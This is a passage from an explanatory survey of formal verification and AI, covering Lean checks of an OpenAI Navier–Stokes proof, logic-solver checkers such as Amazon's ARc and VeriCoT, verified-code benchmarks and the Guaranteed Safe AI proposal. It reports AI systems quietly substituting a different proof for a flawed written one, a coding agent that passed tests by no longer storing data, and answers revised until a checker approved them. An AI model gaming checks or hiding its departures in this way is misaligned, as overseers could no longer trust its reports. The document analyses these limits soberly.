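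Most specialists had been looking for a blow-up without external force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considers the prize problem settled but the main question about the equations still open. Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can never work without a contrived force. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach behind the result, points out that all known fluids are under some external force, so including one makes sense.

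People in this dispute can accept the Lean proof and still disagree about whether Fefferman's alternative C captures the question that made the problem famous. Similarly, some of Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems correctly answered a literal reading that Erdős had not intended. More formal checking would not settle the disagreement in either case.

### Does a Lean proof confirm the written one?

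OpenAI also published a conventional paper on Navier–Stokes. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof does not establish that the paper's argument is correct. They accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the paper contains an error.

Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof uses the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the theorem passed Lean's check even though the written proof was wrong.

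This happens because the propose-and-check loop ends when the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem, whether or not that proof follows the written one. If a step in the original is false, a faithful translation of it would never be accepted, so the model has to repair the step or find another route. If a step is correct but awkward to formalise, the model may also use an easier one instead.

Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's Lean code departs from the paper. The first is an estimate in Lemma 8.6, which takes a function F and solves an equation for another function, φ. The paper requires m + 4 derivatives of F to control m derivatives of φ, but the Lean code requires m + 5, so the Lean version is weaker and does not establish the paper's estimate.

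In this case, a reader can check the paper's estimate by hand. The proof breaks F into waves labelled by pairs of whole numbers k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of each wave is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. By an earlier bound in the paper, solving the equation multiplies the wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)ᵐ. The result is at most a constant times

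(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺¹⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾ = (1 + |k|)⁻³.

The number of waves with |k| close to r grows in proportion to r, so their total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = r⁻², which is finite. Four extra derivatives are therefore enough, provided the earlier bound is right. The Lean code used a sum with exponent −4, which requires one more derivative. This mismatch doesn't imply a mistake in the paper, and the weaker estimate was evidently enough for the final theorem.

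The second departure is larger. To show that two solutions of the equations are identical, the paper needs a bound involving the difference between their pressures. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how much the two velocities differ. Lean's bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, which makes the two bounds hard to compare. The paper's proof cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof instead uses a simpler property of the transform and a different inequality. The kernel therefore never checked whether the paper applied the published theorem correctly.

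Another mathematician who wants to use the paper's version of either estimate cannot rely on the Lean check. The paper still needs human referees, or a formal proof of each estimate as written. If referees found a mistake in the paper, the theorem would still hold, because the Lean code is a complete proof by itself.

Bastounis and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the process may offer "no confidence" in the written argument. A Lean proof that follows a paper's outline closely, even with a few weaker estimates, is evidence that the outline works. Formalisation can also expose gaps, as in two cases described earlier, where trying to write a proof in Lean revealed steps that the manuscript had not justified. Readers learn more if the translator reports its repairs, and developers could require it to record every departure from the text.

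One possible remedy is to translate the finished Lean proof into English. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would have to check the translation and then compare its reasoning with the original paper. The comparison is necessary only if the aim is to show that the original paper is correct. If the translation replaces the paper, it only has to match the Lean proof, though checking this is still demanding for a proof of this length.

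A more direct approach is to formalise the written proof one step at a time. *FaithformBench* (2026) counts a formalisation of a flawed argument as faithful only if it preserves the flaw. The false factorisation would become a separate Lean statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² for every x, and Lean could refute it with x = 0. This would check the written argument itself, but every step would have to be translated faithfully, as well as the final theorem.

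### Can a program always translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can do one part of faithful translation. Suppose a textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if N exists.

If the equation is x + y = n, then x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so there is no such N. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation would therefore set N to 0 and r to 1, and Lean would accept the algebra. The code would prove a fact about the number 1, even though no number fits the textbook's definition.

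A translator that always gave the right answer would have to recognise when N exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this for all equations with nine or more unknowns, even with help from a perfect solver for the halting problem (the question of whether a given program will ever stop). Making the condition on n more complicated produces even harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty. They informally describe faithful translation as "harder than any computational problem".

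The theorem concerns a translator that must give a correct verdict on every definition in an infinite family. It does not apply to one that may answer "I cannot tell", and Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge that a trustworthy translator would often have to give that answer. Experts can check that one formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is faithful without a method that works for every text, just as people routinely prove that particular programs stop even though no program can solve the halting problem.

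The argument also assumes that a text with an undefined term has no faithful translation, but under the standard in *FaithformBench* there is a natural one. The translator can make the hidden assumption explicit by requiring a proof that N exists before the code may use r. Lean would then reject the remark about r until someone supplied that proof. Deciding whether N exists could still be impossibly hard, but the translator could leave that to the prover.

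Both Navier–Stokes mismatches arose because the model proved the same theorem in a different way, and neither involved this kind of difficulty. Bastounis and colleagues found them by carefully reading the paper and the code, with GPT-6 Astra's help.

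## Can arguments in ordinary language be checked by a logic solver?

Most arguments that people rely on are made in ordinary language rather than mathematics. For example, a chatbot tells a passenger that an airline owes them a refund, or a model reads a tax statute and concludes that a family qualifies for a benefit. The logic of such arguments is often simple enough to check with a logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of formal statements can all be true together. A language model first splits the text into claims and translates each one into a formula that the solver can use.

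The solver then runs two tests. The first checks whether the premises and the negation of the conclusion can all be true. If they can't, the conclusion follows from the premises. The second checks whether the premises and the conclusion can all be true. If they can't, the premises contradict the conclusion. If both combinations are possible, the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. Many recent systems use the solver Z3, which handles arithmetic as well as statements that are simply true or false.

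### A refund claim from start to finish

Suppose an airline's policy is: "Passengers get a refund if we cancel their flight, or if it leaves at least five hours late and they do not travel. Nobody else gets a refund." A passenger writes that their flight left three hours late and that they stayed at home. The airline's chatbot answers that they will get a refund.

| Text | Formula |
|---|---|
| Policy | refund ↔ (cancelled ∨ (delay ≥ 5 ∧ ¬travelled)) |
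| Passenger's facts | ¬cancelled ∧ delay = 3 ∧ ¬travelled |
| Chatbot's answer | refund |

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

The solver tests the answer by assuming that "refund" is true. The policy then requires either that the airline cancelled the flight, or that the delay was at least five hours and the passenger did not travel. The airline did not cancel the flight, and the delay was only three hours, so the policy and the facts refute the answer. The solver can also list the formulas that conflict, which shows the airline that the delay was too short.

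If the delay had been six hours and the passenger had not said whether they flew, the solver could not have determined whether a refund was due. It could have returned two scenarios, a refund for a passenger who stayed at home and none for one who travelled, and the chatbot could then have asked which applied.

The table is the weak point. If the model overlooked the policy's second sentence, it would write a rule for when passengers get a refund but none for when they don't. The solver would then report the wrong answer as open. If the model wrote "delay ≥ 3" by mistake, the solver would prove the wrong answer. The passenger also never said that the flight wasn't cancelled, so the model had to infer this from the fact that it left.

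### From solving puzzles to checking arguments

This division of labour goes back to two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC. An, Bayless and colleagues report in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that Logic-LM can translate a problem into several formal languages and revises its own translations. LINC translates each problem several times into first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there exists" to the symbols above. LINC then sends each translation to a theorem prover and takes a majority vote on the results.

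Both systems used a solver to answer a question. Checking an argument that a model has already written is harder because, as *Beyond Correctness* (2025) points out, free-form reasoning is wordy and leaves much of its structure implicit. In *FoVer*, Pei, Du and Jin (2025) built a pipeline that translates such reasoning into first-order logic. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to write solver programs, read the results and repair their own translations. They also graded the programs themselves, because a program can run successfully even if it mistranslates the text.

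### Amazon's policy checker

An and colleagues developed Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), an Amazon service that checks chatbots' answers against a company's written policies. ARc translates each policy once, in advance, so that experts can inspect and correct the rules. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion.

The solver then compares the translations by meaning, so differences in wording or order don't matter. For each candidate claim "if P, then C", ARc counts how many of the three translations imply it, ignoring any that do so only by making P impossible. By default, all three must agree. If one model translates an answer as "you can enter" and the others translate it as "you cannot", ARc reports an ambiguous translation and gives no verdict.

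In an example from An and colleagues, a solver caught an error that two Claude models missed. A senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. With the 40% senior discount, a ticket costs $35.75 including fees and tax. But the policy also lets visitors pay partly with credits, which cost 60 cents for each dollar of value. Using credits cuts the discount to 25%, yet 15 credits bring the total down to $35.34. The solver found this combination and reported that the answer does not follow from the policy.

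Amazon's target is at least 99% "soundness", which An and colleagues define in their own way as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. They tested ARc on 563 answers about policy documents, judging each three times, which gave 1,131 decisions on valid answers and 558 on answers that were not valid.

| Method | "Soundness" | False acceptance rate | Valid answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
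| ARc, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 99.2% | 2.5% | 16.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three model judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 0.2% | 6.6% |

ARc met its target but left 85% of the valid answers unapproved. An and colleagues consider this acceptable in regulated industries, where a company can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to an employee. LINC accepted even fewer wrong answers, largely because it approved almost nothing. In 696 of the 1,689 decisions, it could not produce a usable translation.

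Amazon's measure depends heavily on how many wrong answers the test contains. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, a checker that approved everything would score 99%. The false acceptance rate of 1.8% is more informative, but 10 of the 179 answers ARc approved were still wrong, or about one in 18. The researchers made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition, and real chatbots may make different mistakes. Using the measured rate to set a limit on future errors would require further statistical assumptions.

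Requiring agreement cut the false acceptance rate from 4.8% to 1.8%, a much smaller drop than if the three translations had failed independently. One likely reason is that all three models use the same formal policy, so an error in it affects every translation. Nobody had corrected the policies in this test. In a separate study of the airline Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the formal rules. The share of valid answers accepted rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. However, only 18 answers in that test should have failed, and a checker with a 10% false acceptance rate would approve none of them about 15% of the time.

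ARc's explanations also help chatbots improve their answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers ARc approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. An and colleagues tested whether repeated revision also let wrong answers through, using 14 questions whose answers were not in the source documents. After up to ten revisions, ARc had approved an answer to one question, a panel of three model judges to nine, and a single Claude judge to all 14.

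### Supplying the missing premises

ARc gets a fixed set of rules from a company's policy, but most reasoning draws on facts that nobody has written down. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, and looks for the premises each step needs.

In the paper's example, a rule in the source document gives a child a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The model's first step is that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and its second is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The solver cannot derive the second step because nothing so far connects ages with birth years. VeriCoT therefore prompts a language model for a premise and gets "someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year". Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies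 needs no further premise.

VeriCoT marks a step as contradictory if it conflicts with what came before, ungrounded if no suitable premise makes it follow, and untranslatable if the model cannot express it in the solver's language. If any step receives one of these verdicts, the whole chain fails.

Feng and colleagues make a small mistake in even this short example when they say that the premise about ages would contradict a false step claiming that Charlie is "at most 15". The two are consistent, because an age of 14 is both at most 15 and at most 18. The solver could neither prove nor refute the claim, so VeriCoT could reject it only as ungrounded. To refute it, the solver would also need a lower limit on age, such as that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year, minus one.

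Supplying premises after the fact is risky because any argument becomes valid if one adds the right premise. For example, the invalid argument that John Paul II is a pope because he lives at the Vatican becomes valid with the premise that everyone who lives there is a pope. VeriCoT can use a second language model to judge whether each premise is acceptable or comes from the source. This model accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises across three sets of questions, but its judgments can be wrong.

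VeriCoT passed 45% of the reasoning chains on logic puzzles, 25% on biomedical questions and 15% on tax law. Without added premises, it would have passed almost none. On the logic puzzles, 94% of the chains that passed had the right final answer, compared with 76% of all chains. On the biomedical questions, the figures were 84% and 81%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT proves only that the translated steps follow from the inferred premises, not that the premises are true or the translation is right.

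### Claims that resist translation

*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic solver to check only some of the claims in an answer. A language model sorts the claims, sending mathematical, logical and temporal ones to the solver Z3 and vague, probabilistic and common-sense ones to a panel of model judges. If Z3 runs out of time or cannot read a formula, that claim also goes to the judges.

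VERGE then combines the verdicts into a score. A claim scores 1.0 if the solver proves it, 0.9 if the judges support it, 0.7 if the solver finds it possible but unproved, and 0 if it contradicts the premises. The final score is the average, reduced when the individual scores vary widely. VERGE accepts an answer that scores at least 0.75, provided its claims are consistent with each other.

Suppose the premises are that all cats are mammals and that Felix is a cat, and the answer is that Felix is a mammal and barks. The solver proves the first claim but finds the second only possible, because the premises don't mention barking. VERGE scores the answer about 0.70 and sends it back for revision. If the claim about barking appeared with nine proved claims, the answer would score about 0.88 and VERGE would accept it. An answer could also pass with a score of 0.9 if only the judges had approved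 its claims. VERGE can therefore accept an answer that hasn't been proved, but a developer could get a proof of part of an answer by keeping only the claims that the solver proved.

Sorting the claims improved accuracy. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, VERGE answered 30.5% of Humanity's Last Exam questions correctly, but only 15.2% when every claim had to go through the solver. On logic-grid puzzles, removing the solver cut accuracy from 91.0% to 70.2%. These figures measure correct answers, so they don't show how often VERGE accepted a bad argument. Singh and colleagues warn of "verified hallucinations", in which the solver correctly proves a mistranslated claim and the user sees only that the system has verified it.

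### Checking single steps in Lean

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) checks mathematical reasoning with Lean instead of Z3. A language model turns each step of a solution into a theorem, with earlier results as premises and the new result as the goal, and an AI prover tries to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved.

One problem is about a shirt that costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the model infers that the original price was $36. The Lean version takes as premises that the sale price is 14.40 and that it equals 0.4 times the original price, so the proof is simple arithmetic. But the translator put the difficult part for a pupil, realising that "60% off" means multiplying by 0.4, into the premises. If it had written 0.6, Lean would have accepted an original price of $24.

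Safe translated 30,809 of 43,652 steps (about 71%) into valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 81% of those. A language model that compared the statements with the original steps rated 18.6% of them as poor matches. A failed proof could mean that the step was wrong, that the translation was wrong, or that the prover had given up on a true statement. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps the prover could not prove.

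Because of this noise, Safe can still choose a solution in which a step fails. It feeds the sequence of states into a small neural network, which estimates whether the solution is right, and combines this estimate with a score from another model. Using the combined score to choose the best of five solutions gave one model an accuracy of 60.0% on competition problems, compared with 58.1% using that other score alone. However, this method gives up the guarantee, because it uses Lean's exact verdicts only as evidence for a statistical estimate.

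### Does a failed check mean bad logic?

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used formal tools to check the steps in models' reasoning chains. The tools disproved 52.4% of the steps in chains that ended in a wrong answer and 39.3% of the steps in chains that ended in the right one. Cao and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through unsound reasoning, by exploiting superficial patterns.

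This doesn't follow from the figures alone, because a bad translation can also make a good step fail. Suppose that 5% of the steps in the chains with right answers were wrong and that the tools caught all of them. To reach 39.3%, the tools must also have failed 36% of the good steps. If far more of the steps were wrong, the false alarm rate would be lower. Experts would have to read a sample of the failed steps to find out how many were actually wrong.

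Cao and colleagues found some evidence that translation matters. To build training data, they had a language model break correct solutions into steps, write a formal check for each step and predict each check's output. In 3,706 of 9,162 solutions, at least one output differed from the prediction. Another model judged 62% of these to be consistent, with differences in details such as capitalisation or rounding. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that text that is ambiguous or relies on common sense can produce wrong feedback.

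In one example, the problem asks for the smallest cube that is the sum of three consecutive whole numbers. The answer is 27, which equals both 3³ and 8 + 9 + 10, but the model answered 81. To check its answer, the model wrote a program to test whether 3 × 27³ could equal (3k)³ for some whole number k, which is unrelated to the problem. The program returned "disproved" for the model's reasoning. This verdict happened to be right, since 81 is not a cube, but the test could not have shown why. The model did not accept the result and kept its answer.

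A step can also fail because it is incomplete. In another example, Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie scored lower than Alice, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. The model concludes that Diana beat Bob. The facts neither prove nor refute this, since Diana could have scored higher or lower than Bob. If the tools counted such steps as disproved, some of the failed steps may have lacked only a premise that a reader would have supplied.

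### Vague terms, exceptions and probability

A solver needs every term to have a definite meaning. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who waited and then flew. An and colleagues found that a person has to resolve such ambiguities. A translator could choose either reading and produce well-formed logic, and if three models all chose the same wrong reading, the agreement test would not catch it. Unlike in mathematics, there may be no correct translation to compare with until the airline decides what it meant.

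Exceptions cause trouble because an exception overrides a general rule in ordinary language but not in standard logic. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, except in special cases listed later, such as when the airline denied them boarding. ARc translated the general rule and its exceptions as two separate rules, so for a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated, one rule requires a refund and the other forbids it.

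A solver could use these rules to prove that the passenger gets a refund and also that they don't. ARc avoids this by first checking whether the passenger's situation is possible under the policy. It reported this situation as impossible and listed both rules, so that a person could add the exception to the first. Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, lets users write general rules and exceptions directly, but someone still has to find all the exceptions.

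Solvers also handle uncertainty poorly. A solver can check a calculation with probabilities, but it treats every premise as true. If an argument has ten independent premises, each 95% likely, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. A solver given them as facts would prove the conclusion without indicating that uncertainty. VERGE's judges can take uncertainty into account, but their verdicts carry no formal guarantee.

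### Premises a solver cannot settle

Developers can reduce the risk of false premises by controlling where the premises come from. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a system that checks numerical claims about companies. It takes the figures from machine-readable data in the companies' official filings and chooses the calculation before considering the claim, so a misleading claim can't influence either. It can also withhold a verdict when the evidence is insufficient. The filings could still be wrong, and the method suits claims about revenue better than claims about whether a company treated a customer fairly.

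In the refund example, the solver took the three-hour delay from the passenger's message. If the flight had left six hours late, the airline would owe a refund. The argument against paying would still be valid, but it would be unsound, and one could find the mistake only by checking the departure records.

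## How far do proofs reach into software and the physical world?

A programming language has exact rules for what each instruction does, so people can prove statements about a program much as they prove theorems about numbers. The statement they prove, called the specification, sets out how the program's output must relate to its input.

### Proving that a program sorts

Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts whole numbers and specifies only that it returns an ordered list. A function that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. Requiring the same numbers to appear in the input and the output still isn't quite enough. Given 3, 1, 3, a function could return 1, 3 and lose one of the threes. The missing clause is that each number must appear exactly as often in the output as in the input. In Lean, the full specification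 could look like this:

```
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
  Ordered (sort xs) ∧ SameCounts (sort xs) xs
```

Each list now has only one acceptable output. A simple program called insertion sort produces it by setting one number aside, sorting the others the same way, and inserting the number just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The first step in proving the theorem is to show that this insertion keeps an ordered list ordered and loses nothing. The empty list is already sorted. If the program sorts every list of n numbers, the fact about insertion implies that it also sorts every list of n + 1 numbers. This proves that the program works for lists of any length, which a thousand successful tests could not do because they would cover only a thousand lists.

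A proof guarantees only the properties stated in its theorem, which may leave out others, such as speed. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program with a Lean proof that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged in both steps would also have this property, so the proof doesn't show that files get smaller. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The result passed the tests, and it could also have had a valid proof if the specification had left out storage.

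### How well do models write verified code?

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications collected from programming exercises, software documentation and earlier benchmarks. In vericoding, a model is given a specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. In one task, the program must add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and to represent the correct sum, but doesn't include a method for carrying digits.

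The *AlgoVeri* (2026) benchmark uses three languages. In Dafny and Verus (which checks programs written in Rust), the model adds hints to the code and a logic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, the model has to guide the proof itself. The paper describes the main barrier as syntax in Dafny and Verus, and as proof search in Lean.

For most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the error messages between them. Software rejected known tricks, such as leaving `sorry` in a proof or replacing the specification with one that is always true. The main comparison covered about 2,200 to 2,400 tasks in each language.

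| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures are in the bottom row, but a developer using only one model would have got the results in the row above. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean scores were low because models had trained mostly on mathematical proofs in Lean rather than proofs about code. Verus also requires proofs about machine-sized numbers, which can overflow.

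The researchers then inspected a sample of the successes by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had correctly solved a different task from the intended one.

These programs were mostly under 100 lines long, and the models date from 2025. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, finding bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reported that Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification firm, and took the libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million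 lines, more than ten times the length of the Riemann proof.

Claude proved these properties of the compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, although it still relies on an accurate description of the processor. Security properties also cover less than full correctness, since a library that never reads outside its own memory can still return a wrong answer.

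### Checking an explanation of existing code

Developers also ask models questions about existing code, such as whether a program can use a variable before giving it a value. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed largely at Google, for checking the explanations behind the answers. An agent reads the code and explains its answer. A language model then translates the explanation into facts and rules in Datalog, a simple logic language, and a program checks whether the required conclusion follows from them.

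The method validated 13 of the agent's explanations for 20 real errors involving variables without values. In another test, the agent judged whether the two code fragments in each of 20 pairs did the same thing. It was wrong about eight pairs, and the method caught six of those mistakes. The samples are small, but accepting two of eight wrong answers is a high rate for a formal check.

Sistla and colleagues check only whether the conclusion follows from the agent's claims, not whether the code behaves as claimed. In one of their examples, a loop reads a character from a text before checking that its position is within the text. If the starting position is beyond the end, the first read is out of bounds. Google's Gemini produced an argument that the loop was safe because the position check protected the read. That argument is valid but unsound, and a check of the inference alone would pass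 it. Sistla and colleagues leave checking the claims against the code to future work, which could use existing program analysis tools.

### When the model does not match the code

A similar gap opens when a language model translates a program into Lean and then proves theorems about the translation. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software toolkit, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and consider such a run a good way to find bugs. But they argue that it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because the proofs are about Claude's description of the program. That description might leave out what happens when an operation fails, and every proof would still be valid.

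Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that experts are still needed, but their main evidence comes from outside the company. The team behind a benchmark called SysMoBench asked Claude to describe the part of the database Etcd that keeps several servers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the textbook description from the paper that introduced the method. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

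In another case, a model described how servers running a system called ZooKeeper elect a leader. In the code, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but the description kept both. If a server switched its vote from A to B, its old vote could still count for A. Across the leading models, descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the code.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating programs with conventional software that follows fixed rules. People can prove such a translator correct, and fixing a faulty rule corrects every translation that used it. An easier test is to run the translated description and the original program on the same inputs and compare the results. This catches some mismatches but cannot rule out others.

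People have proved that some important programs meet their specifications. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, and experts worked for years to produce a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input.

Faults in code outside a proof can also undermine confidence in the proof, as the text-handling fault in Lean did. Hardware and the physical surroundings are outside the proof too. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally checked its landing software for internal faults but had no proof that the landing would succeed. In one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

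### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part design for extending proofs to the effects of AI systems on the world. A world model describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the AI's output. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier must establish that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. As with a proof assistant, nobody has to trust the AI that produced the output.

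The guarantee depends heavily on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that a neural network has learned and nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models derived by proof from the laws of physics rank higher still.

They also show how an error in the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that it proves safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

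(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of no errors is about 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000. Guarantees over short periods are therefore much easier to obtain. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests approving an AI system for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

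Specifications become harder to write as tasks become more open-ended. Engineers routinely specify that a drone must stay within a certain region. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

### Can a model of people or biology carry a proof?

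Dickson argues that proofs about the physical world will remain out of reach for the most serious threats. One proposed use is to prove that a machine for making DNA cannot produce anything harmful. In Dickson's view, predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the body's roughly 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Simulating a whole body would also require detailed starting data, and a Google project had mapped only a millionth of a human brain after several years. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise says that such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

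Ammann, who helped write the 2024 proposal, replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. It can set limits on what might happen without predicting what will happen within them. Suppose a warehouse robot needs 1.5 seconds and one metre to stop, and the model assumes only that workers move at no more than two metres per second. A worker can cover three metres while the robot brakes. If the robot always starts braking when a worker comes within four metres, it will have stopped before they meet, whatever the worker decides to do. The proof fails if someone runs at five metres per second, so Ammann would add software that detects when the model's assumptions are broken and switches to a more cautious controller.

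Such limits are harder to set on what people believe or do after reading a message. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could set reliable limits on human psychology. Assuming that any reaction is possible would be safe, but the verifier would then have to reject almost every message because at least one possible reaction would be harmful. The method is therefore much better suited to checking a robot's movements than a chatbot's advice.

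Part of the dispute is about how much the proposal would guarantee. Dickson describes its supporters as seeking failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can include probabilities, and Ammann gives the example of a proof that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding some level. Such a proof is stronger than an estimate from past performance in that it covers every case its model allows, but the 1% figure is only as reliable as that model.

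Supporters also point to narrower claims. A reader of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that the original idea was a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, which requires no simulation of the human body. Such a proof would not cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list of known pathogens. Dickson adds that, even for narrow claims, the owner of a machine has to know that it matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects, and this requires physical inspection.

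The same limit appears within software. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, co-author of an earlier proposal for provably safe systems, argues that engineers can design systems from the start to be provably safe. Another commenter agrees that a program could come with a proof that it resists attack, but asks how anyone could prove that it will never harm other systems, since its normal requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover every system the program might contact, including undiscovered bugs.

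### The programme in 2026

Dalrymple launched the largest test of these ideas, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

ARIA has since narrowed its immediate goals. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled a plan to train specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects,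 including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where the system is mostly software and Dickson's objections are weakest. There is a precedent in an earlier American military programme, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

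ARIA's *Funded projects* lists cybersecurity funding as open, some of the theoretical projects as closed and others as continuing. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices, but has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027, the year the programme ends.

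## What do statistical guarantees promise?

Few arguments in ordinary language come with a specification to prove them against. Developers can still seek a statistical guarantee, which uses a checker's record on labelled arguments to bound its error rate on similar new ones. This works even if the checker is a language model whose workings nobody understands.

### Setting a threshold from past cases

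Suppose a language model scores proofs by how convincing they are, and a developer wants to accept at most 10% of wrong proofs. The developer collects 99 proofs that experts have found to be wrong and sets the threshold at the 90th lowest of their scores. The developer then accepts a new proof only if it scores above the threshold.

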